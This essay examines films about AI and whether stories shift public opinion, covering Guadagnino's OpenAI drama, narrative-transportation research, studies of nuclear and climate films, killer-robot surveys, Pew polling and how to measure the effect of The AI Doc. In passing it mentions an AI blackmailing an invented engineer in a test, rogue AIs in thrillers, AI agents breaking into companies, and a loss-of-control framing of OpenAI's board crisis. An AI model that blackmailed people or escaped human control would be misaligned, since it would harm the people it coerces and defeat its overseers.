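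According to HeadTopics, Guadagnino said in Los Angeles that his subject was not AI itself but the people who invented it, developed it and profited from it. This fairly answers anyone who wanted a lesson in machine learning, and it partly answers the charge of villainy. Particular people sign contracts and launch products, and a film that blamed only competition would excuse them all. Four votes on a board of six removed Altman, so the choices of a few people plainly mattered.

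But the reply works only if the people on screen have real choices to make, and Screen Anarchy's reviewer mainly complains that they don't. The reviewer says that Guadagnino simplifies reality and makes it more "black-and-white", that he makes clever people stupid to keep the message clear, and that Sutskever has no trait except his focus on the task. Cheshire disagrees and calls Borisov's performance the most realistic in the film. If Screen Anarchy is right, the film reduces the disagreement about speed to a contest between a good man and a bad one, and viewers never face the question that troubled the real people, which was whether holding back would make anyone safer if Google or Musk did not.

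*The Social Network* handled this better. Garfield played Eduardo Saverin, the co-founder Zuckerberg pushes out. Aaron Sorkin built the script around two lawsuits, so viewers hear Saverin, Zuckerberg and the Winklevoss twins contradict each other under oath and must decide whom to believe. The film took liberties, as Zuckerberg complained, but viewers could at least tell from its structure that the facts were in dispute. Rich could have done something similar with the testimony from Musk's lawsuit. According to *Deadline*, he instead tells the story in order, with Sutskever as the honest man in the middle.

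Ryan thinks Fincher almost revered his Zuckerberg, a driven and recognisably human young man. Altman instead reminded Ryan of the crooked stockbroker in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, but with the future of humanity at stake rather than a few clients.

Guadagnino touches only briefly on what may be the most instructive part of the story. OpenAI's founders set up a non-profit board so that somebody could overrule the company's managers. In November 2023 the directors used that power and lost it within five days. In terms of the loss-of-control argument, the company had an off switch, but people who would have lost money, work or a leader they liked stopped the board from using it. If the board had won, Altman's successor would have inherited the same staff, investors and rivals.

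## What studies show about films and public opinion, 1983 to 2026

Simon Rich wrote *Artificial* because magazine articles and podcasts had not made people worry about AI, and he hoped that a story would. Psychologists have tested for decades whether stories can change people's attitudes, mostly using short written ones. A few researchers have also surveyed people who watched films about nuclear war and climate change, and an economist studied purchases by people living near cinemas that showed such films. These studies suggest that a film can change how viewers feel for some weeks, but there is little evidence that the effect lasts longer.

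### How a story persuades without arguing

Psychologists call absorption in a story *narrative transportation*, comparing the reader to a traveller who comes home slightly changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, defined it as a state in which attention, feelings and mental images all focus on the events of the story. People weighing an argument compare each claim with what they already know, but absorbed viewers temporarily lose touch with some of that knowledge, and stopping to object would make the story less enjoyable. For example, few people watching Ava escape in *Ex Machina* ask why an inventor so worried about escape would let a power cut control his locks.

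Green and Brock thought that stories also persuade because their events can feel like personal experience and because people take on the views of characters they like. This can happen without anyone in the story stating a belief, so there may be no claim to dispute.

In their first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The story contains no claim that malls are dangerous or that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. The students then answered questions about their beliefs and 15 about how absorbed they had been, such as whether their minds had wandered. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common than the other half did. They also favored restricting psychiatric patients more strongly, scoring 96 out of 120 against 87, though that difference could have been chance (P = 0.07).

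Green and Brock told some students that the story was fiction from a literary magazine and others that it was a newspaper report. Both groups were about equally absorbed and held much the same beliefs afterward.

The experiment could not show that absorption caused the beliefs, because people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict who became absorbed. The paper's best evidence that absorption itself matters comes from a later experiment with 258 people, in which readers given instructions that made the story less absorbing changed their beliefs less.

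Given the result about labels, telling people that *The Terminator* is only a film probably does not stop it from shaping their idea of what a dangerous AI looks like. True stories can mislead too. Katie's murder really happened, but one murder is almost no evidence of how often people are stabbed in malls. Similarly, the blackmail test in *The AI Doc* is almost no evidence of how often AI systems blackmail people.

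Later research mostly supports the theory. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, cite an analysis of 76 articles in which people who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs and attitudes closer to the story's. They also report that people resist stories less than other messages, even when the story is obviously trying to persuade them. Viewers who find a story cheesy become less absorbed in it, so the family scenes in *The Social Dilemma*, which some critics disliked, may also have made the film less persuasive.

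Stories do not always persuade better than facts. According to Green and Appel, one analysis found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. In a review of messages about vaccination, stories did better only about half the time, and the differences were very small. Another study found that stories make people pay less attention to the quality of an argument, which helps weak arguments and may hurt strong ones. If the argument that people could lose control of AI is as good as its advocates think, they have a reason to state it plainly, as the writers in *Writing Doom* nearly do.

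The choice of main character also matters. Green and Appel describe an experiment on Covid vaccines in which a narrator who began as a sceptic and changed her mind persuaded people better than one who had been in favour all along. Daniel Roher follows a similar path in *The AI Doc*, starting out confused and ending by asking viewers to contact their representatives. The experiment suggests that this was a good choice, but it concerned vaccines, and audiences may identify less easily with an Oscar-winning director than with the narrator in the experiment.

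Most of these studies measured people's views within minutes of the story. One analysis of the longer studies found that stories kept their advantage over other messages in changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but not beliefs. The idea that an AI could escape human control is a belief, so films that try to persuade people of it may not keep that advantage.

### A worried audience and an unworried town

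Psychologists can give a story to anyone who comes to the laboratory, but filmgoers choose what they see, and those who buy tickets for a film about a danger are often the ones who already fear it. This *self-selection* can make a film seem to influence opinion far more than it does.

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, and 2,000 of them worry about AI. A documentary on the subject plays at the local cinema and attracts 200 of the worried people and 80 of the other 8,000. It convinces 20 of those 80 that they should worry too.

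| | Worried | Total | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town before the film | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20 percent |
| Audience on the way in | 200 | 280 | 71 percent |
| Audience on the way out | 220 | 280 | 79 percent |
| Town after the film | 2,020 | 10,000 | 20.2 percent |

The film raised worry by 7 points in its audience and by a fifth of a point in the town. It did rather well, since it persuaded a quarter of the viewers who were not already worried. But a reporter who questions people on the way out will find that 79 percent are worried, and if she compares this with a poll of the town, she may conclude that the film raised worry by 59 points.

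Asking the same people before and after removes most of this error, but the audience is still unusual. The reactions of those 80 curious people don't show how the other 7,920 would have reacted.

### Nuclear war on television, 1983

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on ABC on 20 November 1983. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989, *Fallout From The Day After*) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed them again afterwards. They asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. Reports of quick opinion polls had given the impression that the film changed little, which Schofield and Pavelchak disputed.

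Pollsters can easily miss a change like this if they ask only whether people support a policy. A viewer who already supported arms control could start thinking about it every day without changing her position. Similarly, a poll on whether people are for or against AI might show no change after a film about it, even if viewers talked about AI far more than before.

The broadcast also reached people who didn't watch it. Overpeck (2012) describes weeks of media coverage, which drew more of the public into the debate about American nuclear policy. This makes it harder to compare viewers with non-viewers, because someone who skipped the film may have read about it afterward. If both groups grew equally worried, the comparison would show no effect.

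National trends can also be confusing. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, points out that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when *The Day After* aired in 1983. Someone comparing only a 1982 poll with a 1984 poll might conclude that the film had made people less likely to expect nuclear war.

### An ice age at the cinema, 2004

Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* is about climate change but was sold as a disaster film. In the film, warming shuts down an Atlantic Ocean current, and a new ice age begins within days. A climate scientist walks to frozen New York to rescue his son. The film shows the climate changing far too quickly. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) reports that it drew intense media coverage before it opened.

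*Lights, camera … action?* (Howell, 2011) summarises the results of five studies, including Leiserowitz's American one. The American study and both British ones found that viewers became more concerned about climate change. The American study, a Japanese one and one of the British ones found that viewers were more motivated to do something about it, but the other two found no change in motivation. None of the five checked whether viewers then acted because of the film.

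The audience was less self-selected than most. Only 5 percent of one British sample went out of interest in climate change or environmental films, and before the film the sample worried more about terrorism and AIDS than about climate change. When researchers in the other British study asked people to divide £1,000 among five good causes, climate change came last. In Germany, about 36 percent said they came out of interest in the climate, and nearly as many said they liked disaster films.

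Critics of the *Mission: Impossible* films rarely acknowledge that thrillers can reach people who aren't already concerned about AI. People who would never pay to watch experts discuss loss of control did pay to watch Tom Cruise fight the Entity, a rogue AI. But reaching these people is useful only if they come away concerned about something real, and viewers of Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* may have learned to expect climate change to cause a sudden ice age.

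### What people bought after *An Inconvenient Truth*, 2006

Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, by contrast, drew an audience already concerned about climate change. A *Time* article quoted in Jacobsen's *The Al Gore Effect* (2011) joked that "the converted saw the film and worried more" while everyone else watched a pirate movie. Jacobsen, an economist, measured the film's effect without interviewing anyone.

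Jacobsen obtained a list of the 1,389 American postcode areas where the film had played, and records of 12,902 carbon offsets sold by the charity Carbonfund between March 2006 and March 2008. A carbon offset is a payment towards projects that reduce emissions, meant to make up for the buyer's own. He compared sales within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with sales further away. Sales in both areas had followed similar trends before the release, so if they rose only near the cinemas, and only while the film was showing, the film was the most likely cause.

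In June and July 2006, offset sales near the cinemas rose by about 50 percent relative to sales elsewhere. The effect weakened with distance, as expected if people had to drive to see the film, and by October it had nearly disappeared. Offsets covered a year, so buyers who stayed convinced should have bought again the following summer, but Jacobsen found no second rise. Carbonfund did not remind people that their year was up, so some may have forgotten.

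The 50 percent increase amounts to about 182 extra offsets, worth roughly $16,000. Jacobsen estimates that even if every company selling offsets had a similar increase, the film would have offset a year's emissions from only about 5,500 homes. He chose offsets because concern about climate change is one of the main reasons people buy them, so the film could plausibly have had a detectable effect. The film may have had larger effects on driving or voting that nobody could detect.

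Jacobsen also mentions that the share of Americans who blamed human activity for warming rose from 41 to 50 percent between June and July 2006, and he thinks it plausible that the film caused some of the rise. The film can't have directly caused much of it, because it took about $20 million in those two months, which is roughly three million tickets, or less than one and a half percent of American adults. Even if every viewer changed their mind, the other seven or eight points must have come from something else, such as news coverage, the July heatwave or polling error.

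Beattie, Sale and McGuire showed people clips from Gore's film and reported in *An inconvenient truth?* (2011) that viewers became less likely to think they had no control over climate change. This is encouraging for those who worry that frightening films make people give up, but Gore ends by telling his audience that they can solve the problem, so the result may not apply to films without that message.

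### *The Age of Stupid*, fifteen months later

Rachel Howell's study of Franny Armstrong's *The Age of Stupid* (2009) is the most useful one for makers of AI documentaries because she followed the same people over time. In the film, Pete Postlethwaite plays an old man living alone in the ruined world of 2055, who watches real documentary footage from 2008 and asks why nobody acted in time. Armstrong wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists.

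In March 2009, Howell and her helpers asked 241 viewers in the foyer of an Edinburgh cinema to fill in one questionnaire before the film and another straight afterwards. Between 10 and 14 weeks later, 162 of them answered a third. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, reports on a fourth, which 104 people completed in June 2010. The table shows the percentage of those 104 who agreed with each statement.

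| Statement | Before | Just after | 10 to 14 weeks | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel motivated to try to do something | 94 | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| I can do something to stop it getting worse | 89 | 94 | 88 | 87 |
| I do as much as I can | 66 | 52 | 60 | 65 |
| It's worth lobbying politicians | 89 | 88 | 84 | 80 |

The film's clearest effect was to make viewers feel that they were not doing enough about climate change. It also slightly raised their belief that they could help. Both effects had gone a year later. Viewers had little room to become more concerned, because 82 percent of the original 241 were already "very concerned" about climate change before the film, and 62 percent had given money in the previous year to a group that campaigned on it. Howell thought that Armstrong had largely reached people who already agreed with him.

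After the film, 71 percent of viewers thought climate change was at least 66 percent likely to devastate the world by 2055, as it does on screen. Howell had not asked this beforehand, so some of them surely believed it already. Still, that is a lot of confidence in a date the filmmakers chose for a story, and a documentary in which experts wonder whether children will live to start high school could have a similar effect.

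After the film, 15 percent of viewers felt more confused about what they could do, and 11 percent were less convinced that cutting their emissions had any point. Howell recommends that filmmakers include more characters who take action, and that organisers ask people to make pledges at the screening, while they still care. *The AI Doc* follows part of this advice. It asks viewers to act, and the Center for Humane Technology wrote a discussion guide to go with it.

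Intentions were a poor guide to behaviour. Among the people who completed the fourth questionnaire, 20 had been planning by the third to holiday without flying that year because of the film, but nine of them flew anyway. Howell calculated that ten would have flown if their plans had made no difference. People who had decided not to fly for other reasons were much more likely to stick to that decision.

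Viewers were also bad at judging how the film had affected them. On the last questionnaire, many credited it with habits that they had earlier told Howell they'd adopted for other reasons. For many of the actions she asked about, these people made up at least half of those who credited the film. They were probably misremembering rather than lying, because they had come to connect the film with habits such as composting. This is a reason for caution about viewers who say that *The AI Doc* changed how they use a chatbot, and about Bruce Reed's memory of what worried Joe Biden.

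In Howell's study, viewers' belief that it was worth lobbying politicians fell below its starting level. She suggests this was because British newspapers had revealed how members of parliament abused their expenses. She had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't seen the film, so she could not separate the scandal's effect from the documentary's. Less committed people also dropped out as the study went on, and those who kept answering had been more concerned from the start.

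### Killer robots and where beliefs about AI come from

The best-known experiment on films and AI is a survey experiment about autonomous weapons, published in 2018 by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter. They reminded some respondents, chosen at random, of science fiction before asking for their views on "killer robots". They also asked everyone which films they had seen, so that they could distinguish between being reminded of films and having watched a lot of them.

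Reminding people of films about frightening armed machines had little effect on its own. People who had watched more of these films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder seemed to strengthen that opposition among the keenest fans. If that is right, Stuart Russell may have worried too much about newspapers printing a picture of the Terminator beside his interviews. The picture is a brief reminder, and it probably matters less than the films readers have already seen, if any.

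The experiment randomly assigned the reminder, but not how often people had watched films like *The Terminator*. Fans of such films differ from other people in age, sex, politics and probably in how much they read about technology, and any of these might explain their views on weapons. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for the weak effect of the reminder than it does that repeated viewing caused the stronger difference in views.

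Karim Nader and colleagues (2022) asked people directly. They used focus groups and an online survey to study what Americans know about AI and whether entertainment is a major influence on that knowledge, and they concluded that films and television do shape the public's picture of AI. This fits the British survey in which about a quarter of people thought AI meant robots, since few of them can have encountered one. But Howell's composters show the weakness of relying on people's own answers. Someone who gets most of her ideas about AI from films may sincerely say that she got them from the news, and news stories may themselves use images from films.

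Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments are much better evidence of causation than either of these. But Green and Brock's theory gives a reason to expect a different result from a film, because a headline hardly gives readers time to become absorbed.

### Polls and release dates

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly polled Americans on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Their answers can be compared with the films.

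| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 percent | *The Social Dilemma* had been on Netflix for over a year |
| December 2022 | 38 percent | ChatGPT was two weeks old |
| August 2023 | 52 percent | *Dead Reckoning* had opened in July |
| August 2024 | 51 percent | *The Creator* had opened the previous autumn |
| June 2025 | 50 percent | *The Final Reckoning* had opened in May |

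The only big rise, of 14 points, came just after *Dead Reckoning* introduced the Entity in cinemas. The film almost certainly did not cause it, because only a small share of American adults had seen it by then, far too few to account for a rise of that size. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and hundreds of experts signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hollywood's writers had also gone on strike, partly over AI.

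Pew's figure hardly moved over the next two years, even though *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, in which Tom Cruise's character tries to stop an AI from starting a nuclear war, came out in the spring of 2025. The films may have had no effect, or they may have had one that Pew's question can't detect. A viewer who was already more concerned than excited about AI at work, and who now also fears a rogue network, gives the same answer as before. Pew also counts people worried about their jobs together with people worried about extinction, though the two groups have little in common.

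### A film released into a year of incidents

*The AI Doc* opened in March 2026 and sold roughly 100,000 tickets in two weeks, or about one for every 2,700 American adults. A poll of 5,000 people would include about two of those viewers on average. Even if the film had transformed the opinions of everyone who saw it in a cinema, the change would not have been detectable in a national poll.

Streaming gave the film a larger audience, but even a large effect on those viewers would be hard to detect in a national poll. Suppose that five million American adults watched it at home and that it made one in five of them newly worried about AI, a larger effect than most of the films above had. The national share of adults worried about AI would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, while a poll of 5,000 people can easily be off by one or two points.

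The news reached far more people. By the time the film came to Netflix in September, AI agents had broken into real companies, Bill Gates had warned a festival audience about HAL, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. *Ghost in the Machine* was on public television the same week. If Americans were more worried in October than in March, a pollster could not tell how much each of these had contributed to the increase.

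The news also influences who watches. Someone who has just read about a hack is more likely to play *The AI Doc* when they see it on Netflix. A later survey might find that viewers were far more worried than non-viewers because worry had led them to the film.

A film and the news can also change each other's effects. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-disaster at a nuclear power station, opened on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The film prepared people to understand the accident, and the accident made the film seem prophetic, so it may be impossible to say how much each contributed to the public's fear. Howell thought that a film might have little effect by itself but strengthen people's reaction to a later event. Viewers who saw Anthropic's invented engineer blackmailed in March may have taken the summer's hacks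 more seriously as a result, and a survey on the night of the premiere would have missed that effect.

Jacobsen's method would be difficult to repeat for *The AI Doc*. The film played in 786 cinemas, so a researcher could look for extra letters to Congress about AI, or extra donations to campaign groups, from nearby areas. Both are rare enough that even a small audience might cause a noticeable increase. But few people saw the film in cinemas, and streaming then made it available to all subscribers at once, which left no towns without access for comparison.

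An experiment with a control group would work better. Researchers could recruit a few thousand ordinary adults, ask for their views, and pay a random half to watch *The AI Doc* at home. The other half would watch a documentary of the same length about something else. Both groups would see the same headlines afterwards, so any difference three months later would be due to the film, including its effect on how viewers reacted to the news. Paying people to watch would bring in many who would never have chosen the film, which would remove most of the self-selection, though people who sign up for studies are a little unusual too.

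Such an experiment would still not show how a film affects people who only hear about it. So far, that group includes nearly everyone who knows of *Artificial*.
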